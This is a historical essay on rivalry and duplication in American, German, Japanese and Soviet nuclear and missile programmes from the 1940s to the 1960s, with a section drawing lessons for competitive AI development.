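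By the spring of 1944, both of the Army's big enrichment plants were in serious trouble. Abelson had meanwhile been building a larger pilot plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. In an interview for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant*, he recalled being ordered to take a summary of his results to the balcony of a Washington theatre at eight one evening, for a man who would introduce himself. The man was Parsons, who took the news to Los Alamos.

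Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, saw that thermal diffusion could be useful even if it enriched uranium only slightly. Until then, everyone had judged it as a complete route to the bomb. An electromagnetic plant can process only a limited quantity of uranium each day, so it produces more uranium-235 if the uranium going in already contains more of it. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves in April that the plant's production might rise by 30 or 40 per cent. According to OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Groves was not up to date on the Navy's work, but he saw the value of the idea at once.

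Groves approved a full-scale plant, called S-50, on 24 June 1944. To save time, the contractor copied the Navy's set of 102 columns 21 times. All the sets were running by March 1945, after which the project used three methods in series. S-50 raised the uranium-235 content from 0.71 to 0.89 per cent, which put 25 per cent more uranium-235 into every kilogram that entered the next plant. Gaseous diffusion then raised the content to about 23 per cent, and electromagnetic separation raised it to about 89 per cent. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits the progress of that winter partly to the complicated schedule for passing material between the plants, which only a common manager could have imposed.

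The official historians of the American atomic programme estimated that S-50 brought the Hiroshima bomb forward by about a week. Groves later wrote that he would have started sooner and built a bigger plant if he had understood what the process could do. Groves gave his approval about 16 months after Murphree's suggestion.

The Navy's independence was valuable because its separate budget let it keep working on a method that the central committee had passed over, but the separation also helped to hide that method from the people who needed it. Technical doubts were the main reason for the delay, so rivalry between the services doesn't fully explain it. A week was a small gain for a project of several years, although the war ended only nine days after Hiroshima.

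Safety suffered too. In September 1944 a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded in the Philadelphia plant, killing two men and injuring eleven. Investigators blamed the use of steel cylinders with nickel linings instead of seamless nickel ones, which the Navy could not get because the Army had priority for nickel. Competition between the services therefore contributed to the accident. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site, steam burst out when workers started the first set of columns. The manager would normally have shut the plant down, but he kept going because of the deadline. The wartime timetable is enough to explain the Oak Ridge accident, without competition between the services.

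### The turn to implosion

Los Alamos at first planned to set off both uranium and plutonium bombs with a gun that would fire one piece of the material into another. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from reactors contained an impurity, plutonium-240, that would start the chain reaction before any gun could fully join the pieces. The pieces would then blow apart before most of the plutonium could react.

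Since 1943, a small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been studying an alternative called implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it inwards. Many colleagues had doubted that it would work. In the summer of 1944 Oppenheimer gave up the plutonium gun and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, and a test device exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

Ord thinks implosion was so difficult that the project might have abandoned plutonium if it had foreseen the problem at the start. That would have turned out to be a mistake. Neddermeyer's group had cost very little and gave Oppenheimer an alternative. The laboratory could also put its best people on implosion, because the uranium gun was comparatively simple and needed few of them.

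The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Plutonium alone would have given the United States a bomb in the same summer for perhaps a quarter of the combined cost. But nobody knew in 1944 that implosion would work, and the uranium plants provided another way to make a bomb in case it failed. Ord is impressed that the two bombs were dropped within three days of each other, on 6 and 9 August, and credits good timetabling. The two routes finished slightly further apart than those dates suggest, since the plutonium design had been tested successfully three weeks before the first bombing.

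Trying many methods of enriching uranium did not protect the project against mistakes within a method. The wartime centrifuge teams settled too quickly on one basic design and kept adjusting it. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and found them about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A second wartime centrifuge team that started from a different design might have been one of the project's best investments.

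### Who checked the danger

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and burn the planet. Both sides shared this hazard, since a German test could have done it as easily as an American one. Compton, then Oppenheimer's superior, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of this happening. The scientists made further calculations, decided that a runaway reaction was impossible, and carried on.

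Ord credits them for checking, but not for how they did it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos later made a serious error about a hydrogen bomb, which exploded in 1954 with three times the predicted force. Ord suggests that a separate team should have worked through the problem independently and that a "red team" should have made the strongest case for stopping. The project paid for rival teams to find ways of enriching uranium, and it could easily have paid for one to look for errors in this calculation.

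### Germany and Japan

Germany's war office started a secret nuclear project around the end of April 1939, more than five months before Roosevelt set up his uranium committee. Army Ordnance ran one group under the physicist Kurt Diebner. Another group, in the universities and the Kaiser Wilhelm institutes, looked to Werner Heisenberg for leadership. The Post Office, whose minister hoped to interest Hitler in the subject, funded nuclear work at the inventor Manfred von Ardenne's private laboratory in Berlin.

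These groups duplicated each other's thinking. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg, worked out in 1940 that a reactor could make a new explosive element, and Fritz Houtermans reached much the same idea in Ardenne's laboratory a year later. The groups also competed for uranium metal and for heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons and so helps a reactor run. Heisenberg's group mostly used layers or plates of uranium. Diebner's team got better results in 1943 with small cubes hanging in heavy water, but Heisenberg's group did not build a large reactor of that kind until early 1945. Ord writes that this reactor came very close to a self-sustaining reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Adding the several hundred cubes held elsewhere in Germany, with enough extra heavy water, might have made the reaction self-sustaining.

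So division probably did delay the German reactor. It explains much less about the bomb, because even a working reactor in 1945 would have left Germany years from a weapon. Several other causes look more important:

- **Scientific error.** German scientists measured graphite wrongly and rejected it as a material for slowing neutrons. That left them dependent on heavy water, most of it from one Norwegian plant that the Allies sabotaged repeatedly. British scientists made the same mistake about graphite, but the Americans corrected them.
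- **Lost people.** Half of the German nuclear physicists whom the scientific literature cited before 1933 emigrated, and some of them helped to start the British and American programmes.
- **Priorities.** In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large bomb project. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, gives as reasons that a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and that armaments production needed the materials and workers.

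Another reason, according to Belfield, is that Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from the memoirs of Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in which Hitler jokes about scientists setting the globe on fire but seems mainly to have doubted that there was much to gain.

Ord points out that Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Germany could perhaps have afforded a bomb project if it had given up something else, so the decision of 1942 was as much about priorities as about a lack of resources.

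Merging the German groups might not have helped. Heisenberg was their most famous physicist, and if he had controlled all the uranium, he might well have ended the experiments with uranium cubes. Because of the error about graphite, the German groups all worked on one kind of reactor, whereas the United States pursued several methods under one manager, who could move money, people and partly enriched uranium between them.

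In Japan, the Army supported Yoshio Nishina's group in Tokyo, which tried thermal diffusion, while the Navy supported Bunsaku Arakatsu's group in Kyoto, which planned a centrifuge. According to Ord, Japan had about 100 researchers working on the subject soon after 1941 and never had enough uranium. Gosling says the bomb could not remain a high priority as shortages grew. In April 1945 an air raid destroyed the building that held Nishina's equipment. The split wasted effort, but division contributed less to Japan's failure than to Germany's, because a combined Japanese project would still have had no uranium supply and nothing resembling the Manhattan Project's industrial workforce.

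### Why the work did not stop

According to *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), the scientists at Los Alamos thought in early 1943 that they were in "a desperate race with Germany". The United States had little reliable intelligence to test that belief. Late in 1944 the Alsos mission, an American intelligence team that followed the advancing troops, found that the German project had not progressed beyond laboratory research. Atomic Archive dates its failure to mid-1942, before Groves took charge of the American project.

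Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, heard the news from a colleague that autumn. He later wrote that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He resigned. Belfield quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, as saying that Rotblat was the only scientist to do so and that the authorities threatened to deport him if he revealed why.

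Rotblat later tried to explain why the others had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and wanted to leave the debate about its use until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Money probably mattered as well. About two thirds of the spending went on construction, and 1944 alone accounted for half of the total. By the time the news from Germany arrived, the project had spent most of its money and was less than a year from a usable weapon.

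Sunk costs also affected political thinking. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason for using the bomb, whether it came from vanity, electoral calculation or a failure to see that the money could not be recovered.

The scientists who did object were mostly in Chicago. The laboratory there had finished its main work on reactors by 1945, so they had more time to think about consequences than their colleagues at Los Alamos. In June a committee under the physicist James Franck argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and damage the chances of international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. A scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Fermi and Compton, which included the heads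 of the laboratories that had built the bomb, considered ways of demonstrating it without killing anyone. The panel reluctantly concluded that none would persuade Japan to surrender.

On 17 July, the day after the test, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him to weigh the danger of an arms race and not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full terms of surrender and had refused them. The petition never reached Truman. According to Ord, its main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

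### What writers on AI take from this history

Belfield wrote for people who worry about AI but who, he fears, might one day support a national "sprint" to build it because a rival seems to have some real chance, say more than 10 per cent, of getting there first. He argues that the wartime scientists did the same, and that by countering a German sprint that never happened they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. He concludes that people in this position should confirm that a race exists before joining it, be wary when officials insist on secrecy, and remember that such a project cannot easily proceed if its experts refuse to take part.

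Readers raised good objections to Belfield's essay. One accused him of hindsight, since a small chance of Hitler having the only atomic bomb was reason enough to hurry. Belfield accepted that the scientists were arguably right to begin. Another pointed out that he had chosen cases in which people overestimated their enemies, although American officials also underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Belfield replied that he meant the story as a warning, not as evidence that most races are mistaken. The project can still be criticised more narrowly for having no point at which anyone had to ask whether its original purpose still held.

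It is also uncertain how much the Manhattan Project hastened the bomb, and accounts of what would have happened without it can only be guesses. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that the bomb would have arrived several years later, but probably in several countries at about the same time. It warns of a similar risk in pausing AI. Belfield hopes a later bomb might have come after Stalin's death, when international control had better prospects.

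Ord is more sympathetic to the race against Germany, and draws different lessons:

- Keep several routes open, and go back to the assumptions that closed the others. The errors about graphite and centrifuges were not hard to correct, but nobody looked again.
- Consider merging with allies. Ord doubts that the United States could have finished during the war without British scientists, though one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the secrets of implosion to the Soviet Union.
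- Do not leave safety until the end. Even wartime security let key ideas leak within about two months to two years, so a leading AI developer could not count on keeping its lead while it worked out how to control the system.

Ord also disputes the idea, which Armstrong and colleagues' model supports, that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Ignorance drove competition in 1943, when American scientists began theoretical work on radioactive poisons because they feared, without evidence, that Germany might already have a stock of them. But if German leaders had known the size of the American project in 1942, they would very likely have expanded their own. Ord concludes that news of a close rival usually speeds up a race and news of a distant one usually slows it down.

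*IV. The Project* in Situational Awareness compares early warnings about human-level AI to Szilard's alarm, and others have called outright for a "Manhattan Project for AI". The wartime programme and today's AI industry differ in several ways. Groves's factions had one customer, who could start, merge or close any of them and promise their scientists other posts. An American AI company has many customers and investors, and the government cannot simply reassign its staff or combine its model with a competitor's the way Groves combined three enrichment plants.

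By 1941 the physicists also knew what they were trying to build, even though their estimates of what it would take were unreliable. A French physicist had calculated in 1939 that a bomb would need many tons of uranium, while two refugees in Britain put it at a pound or two in 1940. The British report of 1941 underestimated the cost of a uranium plant by a factor of more than 40. Still, a test would show whether they had succeeded. AI has no equivalent test, and people disagree about whether its races have a finish line.

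Finally, an unfinished atomic bomb was worth nothing, whereas an AI company can sell each model it makes on the way to more advanced AI. Those sales pay for the next model and give competitors a reason to hurry even without a foreign enemy. Proof that Germany had no bomb removed the reason many physicists had given for their work, and one of them left the project. Similar news about a foreign AI programme would not take away the companies' customers, revenues or domestic rivals.

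## American weapons laboratories and armed services after 1945

A single command ran the wartime bomb project, but in 1947 a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over its laboratories and factories, and the Air Force became a separate service. Nuclear weapons soon attracted so much money that the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each wanted their own, and from 1952 two laboratories competed to design them. All of these factions answered to the president, but they also had supporters in Congress, which made them hard to control.

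### The dispute over the hydrogen bomb

In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic explosion makes the nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, so the size of the explosion has no natural upper limit. Edward Teller had pressed for such a weapon, then known as the Super, since the early 1940s. The project had low priority until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

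Most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years and six weeks. The physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) that officials and members of Congress were astonished anyway. According to York, those who quickly settled on the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, as the main reply included Teller, Ernest Lawrence and two of Lawrence's colleagues at Berkeley, Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners. The Air Force supported them.

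The commission's scientific advisers, under Robert Oppenheimer, took the other side. Eight of the nine met at the end of October. The General Advisory Committee's report (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. Six of the members nevertheless wrote that the United States should never build it, because using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. They argued that American atomic bombs would be an adequate reprisal if the Soviet Union used a Super. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, since the United States could probably detect a foreign test. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint also depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing.

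The two groups also disagreed about how to use the country's reactors. A reactor's neutrons could make either material for atomic bombs or tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that designers expected to need to ignite the Super. The advisers favoured more atomic bombs, smaller ones for the battlefield, and "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient. The majority asked that nobody treat new reactors as a step towards the Super.

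The commissioners split three to two against building the Super for the time being. Their memorandum to President Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), sets out both positions. Henry Smyth pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean thought that publicly renouncing the bomb might give the Soviet Union a monopoly. He and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed and the Defense Department agreed, to build the weapon. All five accepted that the radioactivity from perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and they hoped to have a tentative answer soon on whether it would.

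Members of McMahon's committee had come back from Berkeley and Los Alamos enthusiastic about the hydrogen bomb, and McMahon planned a special meeting within weeks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that scientists were exceeding their authority by advising on strategy, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. Truman complained that the military was rushing him into a decision. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he had little doubt about the outcome, though he had apparently first heard of the weapon only that October.

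On 31 January 1950 Truman directed the commission to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible. In his letter to Lilienthal, in the *President's Secretary's Files*, he left the commission and the Defense Department to decide jointly on the scale and pace of the work. The advisers had wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. In his announcement, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Truman said only that work would continue on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

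York later asked how much the United States would have risked by waiting. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and in August 1953 tests a bomb of a few hundred kilotons, as it really did. (A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand times that.) The United States already has an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, so it has not fallen behind.
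2. American instruments detect the Soviet test, and a crash programme begins. It has better computers than the one of 1950 and results from the boosting experiments. It produces a true hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.
3. At worst, the Soviet Union tests its own in November 1955, the real date. A few months either way matter little, because building a large stock takes years and the United States has more factories.
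4. More probably, the Soviet Union needs until 1957 or 1958, because it has no American explosion to prove that a better design exists and no fallout to analyse.

The first large American fusion explosion came in November 1952. York reckoned that the crash programme brought the American bomb forward by about three years and added little to the country's security. He had the benefit of hindsight, while American officials in 1949 did not know how far the Soviet programme had got. But he had been the first director of the laboratory that Teller and Lawrence founded, so he was arguing against the case on which he had built his career.

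### A second laboratory

The quarrel continued after Truman's order because Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly. Anne Fitzpatrick's dissertation, *Igniting the Light Elements* (1998), examines why the work took a decade. Fitzpatrick concludes that Los Alamos concentrated almost entirely on one configuration, the "classical Super", until 1951, and she also describes shortages of computing power and tritium. A second laboratory would have faced the same shortages, and Teller had championed the configuration that held the work back. In 1951 he and Stanislaw Ulam, both then at Los Alamos, found a configuration that worked.

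Teller and Lawrence campaigned for a second laboratory anyway. David Griggs, the chief scientist of the Air Force, helped them, and Air Force leaders talked of setting up their own laboratory. In a 1952 memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the acting secretary of defense, William Foster, wrote that recent developments were so significant that the government should re-evaluate its whole effort. The Atomic Energy Commission had resisted a second laboratory but gave in that summer.

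The new laboratory opened on 2 September 1952 at Livermore, California, in the infirmary of an old naval air station. It had a staff of 75 on the first day and 3,100 five years later, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's own history. York, who was 32, put his office in the X-ray room because its lead shielding let him hold secret conversations.

| Date | Laboratory | Test | Result |
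|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Los Alamos | Mike | 10 megatons |
| 31 March 1953 | Livermore | Ruth | Failed; more than half the tower stayed up |
| 11 April 1953 | Livermore | Ray | Failed |
| 1 March 1954 | Los Alamos | Bravo | 15 megatons |
| Spring 1954 | Livermore | Koon | 100 kilotons instead of a megaton |
| 1956 | Livermore | Tewa | 5 megatons |

Mike exploded two months after Livermore opened, so Livermore cannot have contributed much to it, but newspapers gave Livermore the credit. Bartman (2023), who writes for Los Alamos, reports that Los Alamos scientists were furious, and gleeful when Livermore's first two tests failed. Washington Monthly still credits competition between the laboratories with producing the hydrogen bomb sooner, but the dates make that hard to believe. At most, the threat of a rival may have hurried Los Alamos in the last months before Mike.

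Livermore built its reputation on small weapons. Los Alamos was busy with large hydrogen bombs for the Air Force, which left the Army's atomic artillery shells and the lighter missile warheads to others. In *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis attributes the two laboratories' different strategies partly to what the services wanted and partly to an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. Congress supported the competition, and Livermore had to justify its existence as the second laboratory. Under the rule, it did best by looking for work that Los Alamos had neglected.

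Livermore's best opportunity came in the summer of 1956. The Navy then planned to send submarines to sea in 1965, each carrying four 80-ton Jupiter missiles. At a conference at Nobska Point in Massachusetts, Teller asked why anyone would put a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon. He promised a one-megaton warhead, small enough for a much lighter missile, within five years. Teller recalled that everyone else there, including the Los Alamos representatives, said nobody could do it in the near future, and that his own staff were appalled when they heard. The Navy deployed the resulting missile, Polaris, in 1960, with 16 on each submarine.

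Polaris is the best evidence that the laboratories' rivalry improved a weapon. Los Alamos had plenty of customers, but Livermore needed one after a string of failures, so it was more willing to promise something difficult. Polaris also made a nuclear war somewhat less likely to start in panic, because a country whose hidden submarines can survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire first.

### The Polaris duds

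The W47, the Polaris warhead, was also one of the worst failures in the American stockpile. Designers want a warhead to be "one-point safe", so that if its ordinary explosive goes off at a single point in an accident, no nuclear explosion follows. Livermore had not made the W47 one-point safe when the United States and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in 1958. Because it could not test a new design, it added a mechanical safety device that had to move out of the way when the crew armed the weapon.

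*Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), written at Livermore, describes the consequences. Corrosion stopped the device from completing its movement in many of the warheads inspectors sampled. A large fraction of the W47s would therefore have been duds, and the number was rising as they aged. Livermore eventually replaced the primary, the atomic bomb that sets off the fusion stage, with one it knew to be one-point safe, and carried out a nuclear test to confirm the new design.

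Rivalry between the laboratories may be only part of the explanation. Livermore's ambitious promise did commit it to an unusually compact design, and Miller and colleagues say that margins shrink when designers fine-tune a design for its intended weapon. But Livermore did not choose the test moratorium, and in late 1957 the secretary of defense moved the deployment date forward from 1965 to 1960. A single laboratory with the same deadline and no tests might well have fitted the same device.

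Los Alamos made a similar mistake, though it had made no such promise. In 1959 two accidental explosions there killed six people, and the laboratory switched to a less sensitive explosive in its W52 warhead. Its scientists were so confident in their calculations that they did not test the new version as soon as testing resumed in 1961. The Army received the warhead in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally tested it, the warhead produced only a fraction of its expected yield.

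Of the designs deployed after 1958, six of Livermore's 16 (38 per cent) and nine of Los Alamos's 25 (36 per cent) later needed nuclear tests to identify or resolve a problem. The similar rates suggest that Livermore, the newer laboratory, was not unusually careless. However, the count gives a fault that made many of a force's warheads duds the same weight as a much smaller one, and it cannot show how either laboratory would have behaved without a rival.

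Having two laboratories did not always protect against errors. Physicists at both made the same mistaken assumption about how radioactive decay would affect warheads as they aged. The mistake affected seven of the warheads in the count, six from Los Alamos and one from Livermore, even though the laboratories had designed them separately. In tests, one warhead from each laboratory gave half its expected force.

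Miller and his co-authors wrote partly to persuade Congress not to restrict nuclear testing further. Members of Congress had asked for a study by Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, and the laboratory's director commissioned Miller's report alongside it. *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (Kidder, 1987) examined the frequently cited failures and concluded that the existing weapons deserved a high degree of confidence, even if factories rebuilt them without test explosions. Both laboratories needed tests for their work, so Congress could not rely on their rivalry to expose a weak argument for testing, and its second opinion came from a dissenter at Livermore.

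Teller maintained in the 1970s that "the laboratories need each other to keep each other honest". In the late 1980s a Livermore scientist joked to an anthropologist that the Soviet Union was the competition but Los Alamos was the enemy. Yet the laboratories reviewed each other's designs less often and less thoroughly in those years than they do now, partly because test explosions gave each of them its own evidence. The regular reviews that Bartman describes began after American testing stopped in 1992. According to the National Academies, there have been no full design competitions since then. The laboratories now share a supercomputer but keep separate programs for simulating explosions so that they can compare results.

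A rival's criticism can also be mistaken. According to Washington Monthly, Livermore reviewers wrongly declared the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, unsafe at the end of the Cold War. Rivals sometimes compete by being cautious. The government asked both laboratories for an especially reliable warhead that it would deploy without a nuclear test, and in 2007 it chose Livermore's design. Hafemeister explains in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* that this design was more cautious and rested on earlier tests, while Los Alamos had offered a more creative one. Livermore, which the Navy had rewarded for a daring promise in 1956, had learned to win with caution when the customer wanted it.

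### Thor, Jupiter and Polaris

The armed services' rivalry over missiles was more wasteful. In 1955 the Army and the Air Force each proposed a missile that could fly about 1,500 miles, far enough to reach the Soviet Union from Europe. The Army's was Jupiter, from Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Alabama, and the Air Force's was Thor. The Navy joined the Army's programme, although a large liquid-fuelled rocket was poorly suited to a submarine.

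Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, tried to settle the matter in November 1956. He limited the Army to operating missiles with ranges up to 200 miles and assigned land-based missiles with longer ranges to the Air Force. The decision gave the Air Force control of both Thor and Jupiter, according to a reader's notes on Michael Armacost's *The Thor-Jupiter Controversy* (2020). In December Wilson let the Navy leave the Jupiter program and build Polaris, according to the Naval Submarine League. But he did not cancel Jupiter, and the Army went on developing a missile that it would never operate, as Trefz explains in a *Book Review* of Armacost's 1969 history of the affair.

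The Army resisted Wilson's decision. Colonel John Nickerson, an officer in its missile programme, circulated secret material to discredit the decision and faced a court-martial in 1957. That June the magazine of the Air Force's supporters responded with *The Great Missile Hoax*, which accused the Army of "hawking wild claims" and denied that Thor and Jupiter were two competing approaches to the same weapon. Readers learned a good deal about each missile's faults, but only from people who wanted that missile cancelled.

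Wilson had meant to choose between Thor and Jupiter. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and cancelling any American missile became politically awkward. Neil McElroy, who had just replaced Wilson, ordered both into production that November. The United States sent 60 Thors to Britain and 45 Jupiters to Italy and Turkey, and had withdrawn them all by the end of 1963. President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters in Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. By then the Jupiters were a liability because their exposed launch sites made them easy targets for a first strike.

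The second missile was poor insurance against failure of the first, which weakens one argument that supporters of duplication can make. Both missiles used liquid-fuel engines from Rocketdyne and carried the same Los Alamos warhead, the W49, which had the ageing problem described above. A serious fault in any shared part could have disabled both missiles. The wartime project's methods of making bomb material had much less in common, so duplication there gave more protection.

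The Army's independence had some benefits, because it tried different approaches from the other services. Its engineers protected Jupiter's warhead with a coating that burned away slowly during re-entry, while Thor relied on a heavy metal shield. Later American warheads used the Army's approach. When the Navy's first attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the pad in December 1957, von Braun's Army team put one into orbit eight weeks later.

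The same is true of Polaris, which burned solid fuel and was fired from under water. If Wilson had insisted on the joint programme to save money, the Navy might have ended up with four enormous Jupiters on each submarine. Polaris's designers considered submarines with as many as 128 of the smaller missiles and settled on 16 as a compromise between cost and risk. They saved time by inserting a 133-foot section into an attack submarine that was already under construction. In May 1962 the submarine Ethan Allen fired a Polaris whose warhead exploded about 1,000 miles away, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. The whole system worked in that test, but it tested only one warhead, and many others in the stock later proved to be duds.

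Harvey Sapolsky's history, *The Polaris System Development* (1972), attributes much of the programme's success to political skill. The Navy's project office persuaded outsiders that Polaris was unlike anything the Air Force had, and drew possible critics into the work. It also advertised a new scheduling technique called PERT, which Sapolsky thinks did more to keep inspectors away than to guide the engineers. An office can use the same tactics to protect a bad programme.

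Rivalry also made the services examine each other's strategies. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that 36 people testified to a House committee in October 1949 about the role of atomic weapons in national defence. Several admirals attacked the Air Force's new bomber and its plan to destroy Soviet cities, and some called the plan immoral as well as ineffective. These were serious criticisms of a plan that few people outside the services could have judged. However, the Navy had just lost a large aircraft carrier to budget cuts, and admirals spoke less about the immorality of nuclear bombing once they had nuclear weapons of their own. The Cato Institute (2013) argues that American nuclear policy has long rested partly on myths invented to manage Pentagon politics.

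### The missile gap

After Sputnik, the services also disagreed about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would soon deploy. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the forecasts depended heavily on assumptions. The Air Force, which was asking for more bombers and long-range missiles, gave the highest figures. The Army and the Navy, which would have to compete with those weapons for money, eventually gave the lowest.

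The national estimate of late 1959, which combined the agencies' views, projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and between 140 and 200 a year later. That November, the Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, predicted 50 by mid-1960, according to Weapons and Warfare. According to a declassified Department of Defense history, a working group from all three services, the CIA and the National Security Agency then reviewed the evidence and reported in April 1960 that it could find only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam.

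Analysts from all three services also took part in the national estimate of June 1961, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (CIA, 1961). By then the Air Force thought the Soviet Union had roughly 120 launchers, while the Army and Navy correctly thought it had no more than a few. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day explains that the first successful Corona spy satellite narrowed the uncertainty in August 1960, and photographs from a later mission settled the question in late 1961.

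Each service's figures suited its budget, but that does not prove its analysts were dishonest. Howard Stoertz, in a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, recalled that the large disparities did not appear at first. A CIA history (1975) dates the controversy to the estimates of late 1959, the first to focus on launchers, which mattered more militarily than the total number of missiles. When evidence is scarce, an officer who believes in long-range missiles may sincerely expect an enemy to build many of them. The CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) argues that estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributes the crisis to the Soviet successes of 1957 and the habit of comparing what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build. This explanation is plausible, although the CIA was defending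 its own work too.

The Army and the Navy had a reason to doubt the Air Force, and they argued that the Soviet missile force was small before photographs proved it. This useful correction had little effect on the public, because intelligence estimates were secret while alarming numbers tended to reach friendly senators and newspaper columnists. Kennedy made the missile gap a central issue of his 1960 campaign.

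### The Soviet design bureaus

The Soviet Union also had a domestic race, between design bureaus whose chiefs sought the favour of party leaders. Central command did not prevent duplication, but it sometimes ended it sooner. Nikita Khrushchev cancelled Vladimir Chelomei's UR-200 missile in favour of Mikhail Yangel's R-36 after watching an R-36 launch. RussianSpaceWeb quotes Khrushchev's son, who worked for Chelomei, as saying that the two missiles seemed almost identical, but adds that the UR-200 could not stay fuelled for long. The race to the Moon went much worse. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *UR-700 rocket*, Sergei Korolev, who led the main programme, refused to use toxic fuels in his Moon rocket, while Valentin Glushko, whose bureau made nearly all the country's rocket engines, insisted on them. Korolev had to turn to a bureau with little experience of large rocket engines. NASA's *Challenge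 to Apollo* shows officials ordering Korolev and Chelomei to combine overlapping lunar spacecraft, then setting up yet another commission. NASA (2013) concludes that by the late 1960s the Soviet Moon effort was really several separate efforts. The party could overrule its designers, and *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy 1953-1970* finds that it restricted their influence after 1960. But it could not get them to cooperate, and it had too few resources to support several lunar programmes properly.

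### How the American government tried to restrain the services

Washington first tried to divide responsibilities among the services. A 1948 agreement assigned tasks roughly by land, sea and air, but this did little to settle which service should control missiles, since they launch from land or sea and fly through the air. Wilson's 200-mile limit was clearer, but it gave the Army a reason to look for work that the limit did not cover, and the Army put more effort into missile defence, satellites and small battlefield nuclear weapons.

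In 1958 President Eisenhower persuaded Congress to strengthen the secretary of defense. The new law let the secretary assign a weapon's development to any service and removed the service departments from the wartime chain of command. It also created a director of defense research and engineering with authority over all the services' projects, and Herbert York became the first. But Congress let each service's leaders keep bringing it their own recommendations, a right Eisenhower called "legalized insubordination", so a service that lost an argument inside the Pentagon could still appeal to supporters outside it.

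The new powers had some effect. In 1960 von Braun's team moved from the Army to NASA, the civilian space agency, and the Army's part in long-range rocketry ended. That year the secretary of defense also set up a joint staff to plan nuclear targets, because the Air Force and the Navy were preparing to attack many of the same places. The staff coordinated the attacks without reducing them, and its first plan assigned several weapons to many targets.

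Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, grouped the budget by purpose instead of by service. Bombers, land-based missiles and Polaris submarines appeared side by side, so his staff could compare what each would achieve for its cost. He cancelled Skybolt, an Air Force missile, in 1962 partly because Polaris and the Air Force's own Minuteman could do the job more cheaply. The method worked less well when he used it to make the services cooperate. He made the Air Force and the Navy develop a common fighter, but the Navy's version grew too heavy for aircraft carriers, and Congress stopped funding it in 1968.

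Central budgeting mostly kept the services from building duplicate missiles like Thor and Jupiter, but it did much less to limit the total number of missiles. The Air Force had asked for far more Minuteman missiles than McNamara thought necessary, and he settled on 1,000, a figure based as much on what Congress would accept as on his analysts' calculations. By 1967, six years after satellites had disproved the missile gap, the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and launch tubes for 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

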